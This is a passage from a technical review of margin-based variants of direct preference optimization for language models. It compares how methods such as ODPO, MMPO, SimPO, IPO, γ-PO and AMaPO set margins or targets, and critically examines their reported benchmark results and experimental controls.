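| Margin | Log-ratio difference needed | Average change per token | Push at the start of training |
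|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | chosen +2.8%, rejected −2.7% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 60 | chosen +8.6%, rejected −7.9% | 0.95 |

A difference of 20 multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by almost 500 million, and a difference of 60 multiplies them by about 10²⁶. These factors are so large because they are the product of small changes to hundreds of tokens. The margin concerns only the difference, so training could reach 60 by lowering the probability of both responses, with the rejected one falling much further.

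At the start of training, when every gap is 0, a "much better" pair gets only 1.3 times the gradient weight of a "slightly better" pair. The margins matter more later, when the "slightly better" pair's weight has begun to shrink.

A margin can also act like a smaller β. Suppose each response has a fixed number h, and the margin for a pair is the difference between its two values of h. As shown earlier, the learned reward is then s + h, where s is the reward that training would learn without margins. In DPO, the resulting policy is proportional to π₀ × e^((s + h)/β). If h equaled s, this would be the policy that plain DPO gives with half the β. So comparing DPO with and without margins at a single β can't show whether the margins gave the policy new information or only let it move further from the reference model.

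### DPO with an offset

Amini and colleagues call their method ODPO. Their derivation from random errors in perceived value, described earlier, leaves the size of the offset open. They set it to α f(d), where d is the difference between the two responses' scores, α is a constant and f is an increasing function. In the main tests α is 1 and f is the logarithm, which simplifies the loss to

loss = log(1 + d e^(−Δ))

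When the gap is 0, the push is d / (1 + d).

| Score difference d | Offset | Push at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.79 | 0.86 |

Any difference below 1 gives a negative offset, which makes the push weaker than in plain DPO. This happened often in the first test, in which GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews. The scores came from a sentiment classifier and ran from 0 to 0.5 for negative reviews and from 1.5 to 2 for positive ones. A pair with one positive and one negative review therefore had an offset between 0 and 0.69. Two reviews with the same sentiment differed by at most 0.5, so they started with at most two thirds of the usual push. The method seems to have worked here mostly by weakening the push from near-ties, and hardly at all by requiring wider gaps.

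The test was well designed. Amini and colleagues trained with 14 values of β and plotted each policy's success against its divergence from the starting model, so ODPO couldn't look better merely by diverging further. They then identified the runs with the best trade-offs, meaning those that no other run beat on both measures. ODPO produced all of these runs with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500 pairs.

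A second test compared how well DPO and ODPO reduced toxic text from a 2.7-billion-parameter model. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost by half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly caught up, and 57% of the best trade-offs came from ODPO.

The choice of f also mattered. Using d itself as the offset, which makes every offset positive, still beat plain DPO on film reviews. But those policies needed a divergence of about 1 to reach a reward of 0.8, compared with 0.4 for the logarithm. Raising α from 0 to 1 also increased both reward and divergence.

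Only the third test used human judgments. People had scored individual summaries of Reddit posts on a seven-point scale, and the offset was the logarithm of the difference between two summaries' scores, so a one-point difference gave an offset of zero. With GPT-4 as judge, ODPO beat DPO 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time at five sampling temperatures, with 100 posts compared at each. The average is 53.6%, and even if all 500 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would run from 49% to 58%, which includes 50%.

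### Soft labels from score differences

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) turned score differences into soft labels in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO). MMPO sets the target probability for a pair to σ(γd), where d is the score difference and γ is a tunable constant. The loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap equals γd.

The researchers trained Gemma and Llama models on two datasets. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10. SHP contains replies to Reddit posts, each with a score based on readers' votes, which also depend on how many people saw the reply. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of 10.

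| Model and data | Before preference training | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains on UltraFeedback are small for a benchmark of 80 two-turn conversations. The gains are larger on SHP, where plain DPO made the 7B model worse.

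Kim and colleagues ran the control missing from Apple's report on soft labels, giving every UltraFeedback pair the same soft target. The 7B model's score fell to 7.12, below plain DPO's. Softening alone therefore doesn't explain the benefit of MMPO, which seems to depend on softening some pairs more than others.

Dropping the 43% of SHP pairs with the smallest vote differences raised the 7B model's score with plain DPO from 6.49 to 7.08, which is about 80% of MMPO's gain. On SHP, then, the votes helped mostly by identifying which pairs were unreliable. On UltraFeedback, dropping close pairs lowered the score.

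Soft targets also limited overfitting. In the third pass over UltraFeedback, DPO's reward gaps on held-out pairs rose sharply and its MT-Bench score fell, while MMPO's gaps stayed moderate and its score rose. On older human preference data, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy was 0.10 for MMPO and 0.20 for DPO.

### What accurate ratings could gain in theory

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, start from the objective rather than the loss. They add the ratings to the reward that the policy should maximize, with a weight c, and repeat the algebra behind DPO. The result is the margin loss with

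m = c × (rating of chosen response − rating of rejected response)

This is ODPO with the plain difference as its offset. The new part is a theory of how large c should be.

The theory compares the average squared error of the rating differences, measured against the true reward gaps, with a bound on DPO's error. The bound shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, but it contains the factor e^(4R), where R is the largest possible reward. Raising R from 1 to 2 multiplies that factor by about 55. As shown earlier, near-unanimous choices provide little information about the size of a reward gap, whereas a rating measures it directly.

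Viano and colleagues prove that if c equals DPO's error divided by the ratings' error, the guarantee for the trained policy depends on the smaller of the two errors. Accurate ratings therefore improve on DPO's guarantee, while inaccurate ones leave it roughly unchanged. If the rating error is fixed, the advantage disappears once there are enough comparisons, which is consistent with Meta's finding that margins helped less as its data grew.

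The method protects against bad ratings only with the right c, and in practice a developer knows neither error. The researchers tuned c on Zephyr-7B using GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, with standard errors between 1.1 and 1.5 points.

| Margin per rating point (c) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.7% |
| 1 | 23.4% |
| 4 | 17.8% |
| 10 | 16.0% |
| 12.5 | 15.2% |
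| Starting model | 15.1% |

A badly chosen c could eliminate the benefit. The best value also changed with the model. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the best setting gave the ratings 20 times as much weight, a difference the theory doesn't explain.

To test the effect of wrong ratings, Viano and colleagues swapped the two scores in 10% or 30% of the pairs. The trained Llama model was almost unaffected with c = 1 but got worse quickly with c = 4. Adding random noise to the scores gave a similar pattern. Swapping the scores makes the margin negative but doesn't reverse the preference. If the scores differ by 3 and c is 1, the initial push falls from 0.95 to 0.05, so the pair initially has almost no effect on training.

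With c = 1 for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the method ranked first in three of six comparisons with other DPO-style methods and second or third in the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the models' responses by comparing them with GPT-4's.

A second version keeps the plain DPO loss and adds a penalty:

(rating difference − Δ)² / (2V)

where V stands for the variance of the rating errors. It can also train on pairs without ratings, and with only half the pairs rated it still beat DPO. But the best V was 0.01, which makes the penalty so steep that it holds the gap within 0.01 of the rating difference. On rated pairs, the human or AI choice then hardly matters, and the method is nearly the same as fitting the ratings alone. It nonetheless scored well above a ratings-only method in the paper's tests, perhaps because the researchers trained that method with a tenth of the learning rate.

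### A different scale for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues used strength categories from human comparisons, which none of the experiments above did. They coded NVIDIA's combined labels as 1, 2 and 3, and also learned a scale q for each prompt, limited to between 0.5 and 2.

Because most prompts have only one pair, the researchers estimated q from all the prompts together, in four steps:

1. They split the prompts into five groups and trained five pilot policies with fixed margins, each on four of the groups.
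2. For each pair, they took the implicit reward gap from the pilot that hadn't trained on its prompt.
3. They trained a small network to predict q from a summary of the prompt. A gap that falls short of its margin favors a larger q, and a gap that exceeds it favors a smaller one.
4. They froze the network and trained the final policy.

The final loss uses either (Δ − m)/q, which keeps the required gap at m, or Δ/q − m, which changes it to qm. These are the two placements compared earlier.

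Either way, q acts mostly as a weight on the prompt. For a pair with a margin of 2 and a gap of 0, the push under the first version is 1.96 if q is 0.5 and 0.37 if q is 2, a more than fivefold difference. The strength label changes the initial push by a factor of only 1.3.

Khorasani and colleagues say that the scale need not measure how noisy the raters were. In an earlier variant, they trained the network to predict disagreement among raters. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual disagreement on held-out prompts, but the resulting 1B policy still beat plain DPO 54.4% of the time, about as often as several other variants.

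The full method also divides each log-ratio by the response's length in tokens, then multiplies by a constant so that typical gaps keep their size. Without the division, long responses can reach a margin through tiny changes in the probabilities of many tokens.

### The common test on HelpSteer3

Khorasani and colleagues trained every method on HelpSteer3, starting from Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They trained each final policy for 150 updates of 128 pairs, about half a pass over the data. They then used a Skywork reward model to compare its responses with those of plain DPO. The table gives win rates on 800 prompts, with 95% intervals. SimPO, which the next section explains, uses response length and one constant margin.

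| Method | Use of strength labels | 8B model | 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins | Margins of 1, 2, 3 | 54.8% (51.4–58.2) | 50.6% (47.2–53.9) |
| ODPO | Margins of 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 | 52.8% (49.4–56.2) | 51.4% (47.9–54.8) |
| MMPO | Soft labels | 45.8% (42.4–49.2) | 49.1% (45.8–52.4) |
| SimPO | None | 58.9% (55.6–62.4) | 51.2% (47.7–54.8) |
| Learned scale, Δ/q − m | Margins of 1, 2, 3 | 53.3% (49.9–56.7) | 56.9% (53.6–60.3) |
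| Learned scale, (Δ − m)/q | Margins of 1, 2, 3 | 55.8% (52.4–59.2) | 55.9% (52.4–59.3) |
| Full method without learned scale | Margins of 1, 2, 3 | 56.6% (53.1–60.0) | – |
| Full method | Margins of 1, 2, 3 | 65.3% (62.0–68.6) | 61.5% (58.1–64.8) |

The full method is clearly ahead at both sizes. Longer answers don't explain its lead, since the 8B policy's responses were 4% shorter than DPO's. Plain DPO hadn't damaged the original 8B model either, since it beat that model 59.4% of the time. The full method beat the original model 70.1% of the time.

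The ODPO and MMPO rows are weaker evidence about those methods than their names suggest. ODPO here has no logarithm, so it is the fixed-margin method with every margin cut by a quarter. MMPO's targets are 0.90, 0.988 and 0.999 for the three categories, so its loss treats "better" and "much better" almost exactly as plain DPO does. The researchers tried four settings on a separate set of prompts and chose the steepest, after softer labels, closer to Apple's, did worse.

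The fixed margins showed no advantage under a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compared the 8B policies' responses with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 AlpacaEval instructions. The scores below adjust for length.

| Method | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|
| Full method | 21.6% |
| Full method without learned scale | 17.8% |
| ODPO | 17.3% |
| Plain DPO | 16.4% |
| Fixed margins | 15.7% |
| SimPO | 15.3% |
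| MMPO | 13.7% |

Each score has a sampling error of a little over one point, so among the top scorers only the full method is clearly better than plain DPO. On HelpSteer2, with the 1B model and only 224 prompts, fixed margins won 52.2% of comparisons with DPO, SimPO won 62.9% and the full method won 64.7%.

### Limits of the comparison

The full method requires much more training than plain DPO. For the 8B model, the five pilots took 1,133 updates in total, in addition to the final 150, while plain DPO took only 150. The pilots aren't needed after training, and other runs can reuse them, but nobody has shown how well DPO would perform with the same total amount of training.

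Khorasani and colleagues also tuned the methods unevenly. They searched over settings for the margin methods and SimPO but list no alternatives for plain DPO, whose β stayed at 0.05. They chose settings on the 1B model and reused them on the 8B model. Another baseline, which adjusts β from batch to batch, won only 8.7% of its 8B comparisons and produced responses more than twice as long as DPO's, so some settings evidently transferred badly.

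Each policy in the main tables was trained with a single random seed, and the intervals reflect only variation in the choice of test prompts. Repeating three earlier 1B variants with a second seed changed their win rates by less than a point.

A less reassuring entry in the comparison uses the method from *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which adjusts margins during training without strength labels. With the formulas and settings that Khorasani and colleagues give, these margins come to less than 0.0001, so the entry is in effect a second run of plain DPO. Yet with the 1B model it "beat" the first run on 54.6% of the 800 prompts (interval 51.3 to 57.9%), almost the same as the 54.8% for fixed margins with the 8B model.

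### How much of the gain comes from the labels

Including a separate set of 400 prompts gives a steadier estimate. Over all 1,200 prompts, the accidental repeat of DPO won 52.1% with the 1B model and 51.1% with the 8B model. Fixed margins won 50.6% and 55.9%, each plus or minus about 3 points. So fixed margins probably helped the 8B model a little, as judged by the Skywork model, and had no measurable effect on the 1B model.

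Even that small gain can't all be credited to preference strength, because fixed margins increase the push on every pair, whatever its label. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiment, using the same margin for every pair raised the win rate nearly half as much as using margins based on AI score differences. Khorasani and colleagues did not test DPO with a constant margin as the only change.

The learned scale accounts for the largest identifiable part of the full method's gain. Removing it lowers the 8B model's win rate against DPO by 8.8 points, and the full method beats the version without it 57.7% of the time (54.3 to 61.0%). Without the scale, the method still leads plain DPO by 6.6 points, due to margins, length normalization or both. SimPO, which uses length normalization but no strength labels, leads DPO by 8.9 points, so length normalization could account for the whole 6.6-point lead.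 This comparison is only suggestive because SimPO differs in other ways, notably in having no reference model.

The labels may also contribute indirectly, because the network learns q from how far each pilot's gap falls short of a margin set by the label. A scale fitted to constant margins might work just as well, or much worse. Shuffling the strength labels among the training pairs and repeating the whole procedure would show how much the labels matter, since the average margin, the length normalization and the extra computing would stay the same.

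## What do margins do in direct preference optimization when nobody rated strength?

A margin changes training even if it contains no information about how strongly people prefer one response to another, and several variants of DPO use one this way. The margin may be a constant that the developer picks, or it may come from the policy's own gaps between the two responses or from a separate reward model. These methods need only plain choices between responses.

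### One constant for every pair

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped DPO's reference model, which cut training time by about 20%. They score a response by a, its average log-probability per token. The loss is

loss = −log σ(β a(chosen) − β a(rejected) − m)

where m is the same for every pair. Each update computes the two averages under the current policy and widens the gap with a push of σ(m − Δ), as in Llama 2's loss. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a margin of 0.5 to 1.5. With β = 2 and m = 1, the gap reaches the margin when the chosen response's average log-probability is 0.5 higher, so its tokens are typically about 1.65 times as probable as the rejected response's.

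DPO's gap measures change from the reference model, so it can be positive while the policy still assigns the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Meng and colleagues found this, measured per token, in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) describes the same fact in terms of margins. If the gap is measured in plain log-probabilities, DPO already has a margin equal to β times the reference model's gap. This margin is negative for any pair where the reference model favors the rejected response. SimPO replaces it with a positive constant.

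Meng and colleagues tested the margin and the length averaging by removing each separately. The table gives the win rates for two versions of Mistral 7B.

| Method | Base model, AlpacaEval 2 | Base model, Arena-Hard | Instruct model, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct model, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| SimPO without margin | 16.8% | 11.7% | 30.9% | 20.5% |
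| SimPO without length averaging | 11.9% | 9.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% |

Length averaging matters more than the margin. Without length averaging, the model wrote long, repetitive text. The margin accounts for 4.7 points of SimPO's 6.4-point lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with the base model, but only 1.2 of 5.3 points with the instruct model. Sun and colleagues, who developed the γ-PO method described below, report standard errors of 1.2 to 1.5 points for scores on this benchmark, so the 1.2-point gain could easily be chance.

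As the margin grew, SimPO's ranking accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but its win rate rose and then fell. A developer who picks the margin by ranking accuracy alone would therefore set it too high. Larger margins also lowered the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses. As with DPO, training can widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses by making both less probable.

*ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the best constant margin depends on the data. They trained a small model with margins of 1, 3 and 6. On pairs with small gaps, its win rate fell from 49.5% to 46.9% and then to 3.2%. On pairs with large gaps, it stayed between 30% and 32%. But they used a β of 2 for the first group and 10 for the second, so a margin of 6 required a per-token gap of 3 in the first group and 0.6 in the second. The difference in β alone could explain the result.

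### A target that a gap can overshoot

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object that DPO lets the gap grow without limit when every label for a pair agrees. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses a squared loss:

loss = (D − T)²

Here D is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, before multiplying by β, and T is a fixed target. Each update pushes D towards T for every pair in the batch, whether D is above or below T. With T = 5, a pair with D = 2 gets an upward push of 6, and a pair with D = 10 gets a downward push of 10. SimPO would still push the second pair's gap wider, if only slightly.

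Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, describes T as one uniform target for every pair. That is true of a pair with a single label, but conflicting labels on similar pairs change the gap that minimizes the loss. Let D now be A's log-ratio minus B's. If a share p of raters choose A, the average loss is p(D − T)² + (1 − p)(D + T)², which is lowest at D = (2p − 1)T. An 80–20 split gives 0.6T, a 60–40 split gives 0.2T and a unanimous choice gives T. IPO therefore still responds to disagreement, but a unanimous preference no longer pushes the gap to infinity.

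Azar and colleagues demonstrated IPO on small illustrative problems. IPO has mostly done worse than DPO with language models. It trailed DPO by 3.3 to 6.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 in Meng and colleagues' four settings, but led by 1.5 to 2 points on Mistral's instruct model in the experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues. None of these comparisons separates the effect of the fixed target from that of the squared loss.

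### A target taken from the starting model

Fan and colleagues also use a squared distance from a target, but their loss almost disappears once the gap passes it. They measure the gap as a ratio:

R = [a(chosen) − a(rejected)] / |a(chosen) + a(rejected)|

R always lies between −1 and 1, and β cancels out. For example, if the average log-probabilities are −0.8 and −1.2, R is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. The loss is f(ξ − R)², where ξ is the target and f is a leaky ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero.

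The method has three steps:

1. Compute R for every training pair under the starting model.
2. Set ξ at the 95th percentile of these values if a strong reward model picked the pairs, or at the 99.9th if a weaker one did.
3. Train the policy with this ξ for every pair, treating the denominator of R as a constant in each update.

The four targets ranged from 0.28 to 0.90. A target of 0.35 requires the rejected response's average log-probability to be about twice as far below zero as the chosen one's. A target of 0.90 requires it to be 19 times as far, so the cut-off probably affected very few pairs in the dataset with that target.

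On AlpacaEval 2, ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points in four settings. Fan and colleagues also trained a model to write database queries, which they could check by running them. The two methods scored almost the same on this task, at 69.0% and 68.7%.

Their best-controlled experiment removed the leaky ReLU, so that the loss shrank gaps that exceeded the target, as IPO does. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the untrained starting model's 24.0%. With an ordinary ReLU, which removes this shrinking effect, the score was 57.2%. This is strong evidence against shrinking wide gaps in this method, although such a large drop is surprising when only 5% of pairs began above the target. Setting the target too high did as much damage. Moving ξ to the 99.9th percentile on the same data cut the score to 19.2%, and the model repeated itself.

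Fan and colleagues say the ratio and the target can't be switched off separately, because each is part of the loss's definition. They could still have kept SimPO's loss and set its margin from a percentile of the initial gaps. That would have shown whether the improvement came from how they chose the margin or from the new loss.

### Margins that follow the policy's own gaps

Two methods keep SimPO's loss but give each pair a new margin in every batch. They change the margins in opposite directions.

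γ-PO, from Sun and colleagues, gives larger margins to pairs that the policy already separates well. Their example is a question about relieving work stress. Hiking at weekends and stretching during breaks are both sensible answers, so a preference between them is ambiguous. A preference for a sensible answer over advice to drink more alcohol is clear. For each batch, the algorithm computes the gaps and then finds the margins that minimize

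Σ −log σ(Δᵢ − mᵢ) + λ × (divergence of the margins' shares from equal shares)

It then updates the policy with those margins. The first term favors small margins, most strongly where the gap is small, and the second keeps the margins similar. The penalty compares only shares, so the formula doesn't stop all the margins from shrinking to zero together. In the paper's plots, the margins stay close to the starting constant, so the code presumably holds their overall size steady.

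(This is the method whose margins came out near zero in the HelpSteer3 comparison, which therefore reveals little about it.)

AMaPO, from Deng and colleagues, gives larger margins to pairs that the policy gets wrong. Each update computes the mean μ and standard deviation s of the gaps in the batch, and then, for each pair,

d = μ(μ − Δ) / s

The margin is βe^d if d is positive and zero otherwise, and it is held constant during the update. Pairs above the batch average normally have no margin, which is the same cut-off that Qin, Feng and Yang used for reward models.

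The next table applies these rules to a clear pair with a gap of 2 and an ambiguous pair with a gap of 0.1. The constant margin is 1. For γ-PO, λ is 1 and the two margins must average 1. For AMaPO, β is 3, and the batch has a mean and standard deviation of 1.

| Rule | Margin, clear pair | Margin, ambiguous pair | Push, clear pair | Push, ambiguous pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
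| Constant | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| γ-PO | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| AMaPO | 0 | 7.4 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

γ-PO shifts some of the push to the clear pair, but the ambiguous pair still gets twice as much. This is true in general. At the minimum of γ-PO's formula, the pair with the larger margin always has the weaker push, so the method can narrow the difference but not reverse it.

AMaPO's push is close to all or nothing. When a pair's gap drops below the batch average of 1, its margin jumps from 0 to 3 and its push from 0.27 to 0.88. A pair ranked wrongly by 1 gets a margin of 22, but the push can't exceed 1, so most of the margin added by the exponential has almost no effect.

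AMaPO's formula also reverses when the batch average is negative, so pairs above the average get the margin and pairs below it get none. This could happen often early in training, because the median gap under the starting model was about zero in all four of Fan and colleagues' datasets. It should stop once training makes the average gap positive.

γ-PO raised SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.1 points on Llama and Gemma, 1.9 on Mistral and 5.7 on Qwen. The gains on Arena-Hard were larger, at 2.2 to 6.7 points. Both versions average over length, so the comparison isolates the change from a constant to an adaptive margin, apart from the tuning of λ. The tests on DPO are less clean, because γ-DPO adds a margin where there was none and also makes it adaptive.

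Sun and colleagues attribute γ-PO's success to its cautious treatment of doubtful labels. If that were the main reason, its lead over SimPO should grow as the labels get worse. They flipped some labels in Mistral's training data and compared γ-PO with SimPO and a label-smoothing method.

| Labels flipped | γ-PO's lead over SimPO | Label smoothing's lead over SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 points | 0.2 points |
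| 10% | 1.4 points | 1.0 points |
| 20% | 1.6 points | 1.0 points |

γ-PO stayed ahead, but its lead didn't grow as the noise increased, while the lead from label smoothing did. The leads are averages over three benchmark scores. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they don't support the explanation.

AMaPO beat SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 4.4 and 2.8 points with base models and by 1.4 and 2.4 points with instruct models. The SimPO scores are identical to those Meng and colleagues published, so differences in set-up between the two papers may have contributed to the gap. AMaPO also averaged 0.6 to 1.7 points higher on RM-Bench, where Deng and colleagues used the policies' own probabilities to rank the responses.

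They tested the parts of the margin on two versions of Llama.

| Method | Base model, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct model, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 22.0% | 44.7% |
| AMaPO | 26.3% | 46.1% |
| AMaPO without the exponential | 24.0% | 47.1% |
| AMaPO without the zero margin for well-separated pairs | 22.3% | 48.6% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that every part is essential. The base model's results fit that conclusion, but the instruct model did better on this benchmark without the zero margin, which is central to their argument about wasted updates. (Its score on MT-Bench did fall, from 7.2 to 6.7.)

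### Using a reward model to find the hard pairs

Rho first trains an ordinary reward model on the same pairs. Let h be its gap for a pair, which is negative if it disagrees with the label. The policy then trains on the DPO loss with a weight:

loss = −w log σ(Δ), with w = σ(ch) / σ(h)

The multiplier c is above 1 when the size of h is below a cut-off, and below 1 when the size of h is above that cut-off. If the reward model contradicts the label by more than the cut-off, w is 1.

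Nothing is subtracted from the gap, but Rho shows that the weights change its target. Below the cut-off, if the labels follow the reward model's probabilities, the loss is lowest at Δ = ch instead of Δ = h. With c = 4, a pair with h = 0.5 has a target of 2, as if 88% of raters preferred the chosen response instead of 62%.

The next table gives the weights for several pairs. The cut-off is 7, and the multiplier is 4 well below it and 0.2 well above it.

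| Reward model's view of the label | h | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agrees | 8 | 0.83 |
| Slightly agrees | 0.5 | 1.42 |
| Slightly disagrees | −0.5 | 0.32 |
| Disagrees | −2 | 0.003 |
| Strongly disagrees | −8 | 1 |

Rho describes this as amplifying hard pairs and damping easy ones. But the amplification always less than doubles a pair's weight, while a moderate disagreement with the label almost removes the pair from training. Much of the method's effect may therefore come from discarding doubtful labels, as with the ensemble margins for reward models. Oddly, the pairs whose labels conflict most with the reward model's scores keep their full weight. Rho exempts them because the formula would give them enormous weights, but setting their weights to zero would be just as stable.

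The damping is weak and can never lower a target by more than log 2, or about 0.7. For a pair with h = 8 and c = 0.2, the target is 7.8. The formula ch would give 1.6, but it leaves out the exception for strong disagreement.

Rho tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B on 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries. Gemini 3 Flash judged the results on 1,000 posts, with each pair of summaries shown in both orders. The net win rate (wins minus losses) was 31 to 35% against plain DPO, 65 to 68% against IPO, and only 2 to 11% against β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch.

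A second comparison tested the two parts of the weighting separately. Against the starting model, plain DPO had a net win rate of 42 to 45%, damping alone 48 to 52%, and amplification alone 80 to 83%. The full method did about as well as amplification alone, except when the model always picked the most probable next token, where the full method led by 5.2%. The comparison used no length averaging, and Rho tuned DPO's β over a tenfold range, so the gain probably isn't just due to a smaller β. Rho acknowledges that the evidence comes from one model and one task.

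Rho used summaries from OpenAI's dataset and kept only pairs with a confidence rating, but took h from the reward model. Also testing weights based on the labelers' confidence would have allowed a direct comparison between a human signal and a model's estimate.

### Should training push ambiguous pairs further apart?

Sun and colleagues want to push responses apart less when the gap between them is small, because the labels on such pairs are more likely to be uncertain and a policy that fits them closely may learn weak or conflicting preferences. Fan and colleagues add that similar responses share many tokens, so a large margin forces apart text that hardly differs.

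Deng and colleagues argue the opposite, that pairs with small or negative gaps are the ones the policy hasn't learned and that updates on the rest are mostly wasted. Rho also wants more weight on subtle preferences, arguing that they are the most informative, and cites the success of amplification alone.

Part of the disagreement is about what a small gap means. The two responses may be about equally good, or the policy may not have learned yet which is better, and the policy's gap alone can't distinguish these cases. For the instruct models, the researchers had each model write five responses per prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Each pair therefore has the largest difference that the reward model found among the five, yet the starting model gave the rejected response the higher average log-probability in about half of the pairs. Most of those small or negative gaps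 probably reflect how the policy tends to write rather than doubt about the label, which is a reason to push harder to separate the responses.

Human data with one label per pair is different because if readers split evenly over two "Jabberwocky" recipes, a strong update on each label makes the policy swing between them without learning anything. A second judgment of the pair helps, and Rho's method is the only one of these that uses one during training. It makes a larger update on a close pair when the reward model's ranking matches the label and a smaller one when it doesn't.

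The benchmark results don't settle the question. Averaged over four settings each, γ-PO beat SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points, and AMaPO and ξ-DPO each beat it by 2.8. If the choice of pairs mattered most, two opposite rules probably wouldn't produce such similar gains. Extra tuning, or a tendency to publish successful methods, could explain much of the improvement. A simple check would be to reverse each rule and keep everything else unchanged.

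Strength ratings could also help decide between the two sides. If the policy's smallest gaps in HelpSteer3 fell mostly on pairs that raters called "slightly better", it would make sense to give those pairs smaller margins, as γ-PO does. If many fell on "much better" pairs, the policy would be missing differences that people find obvious, and those pairs should get the larger margins.
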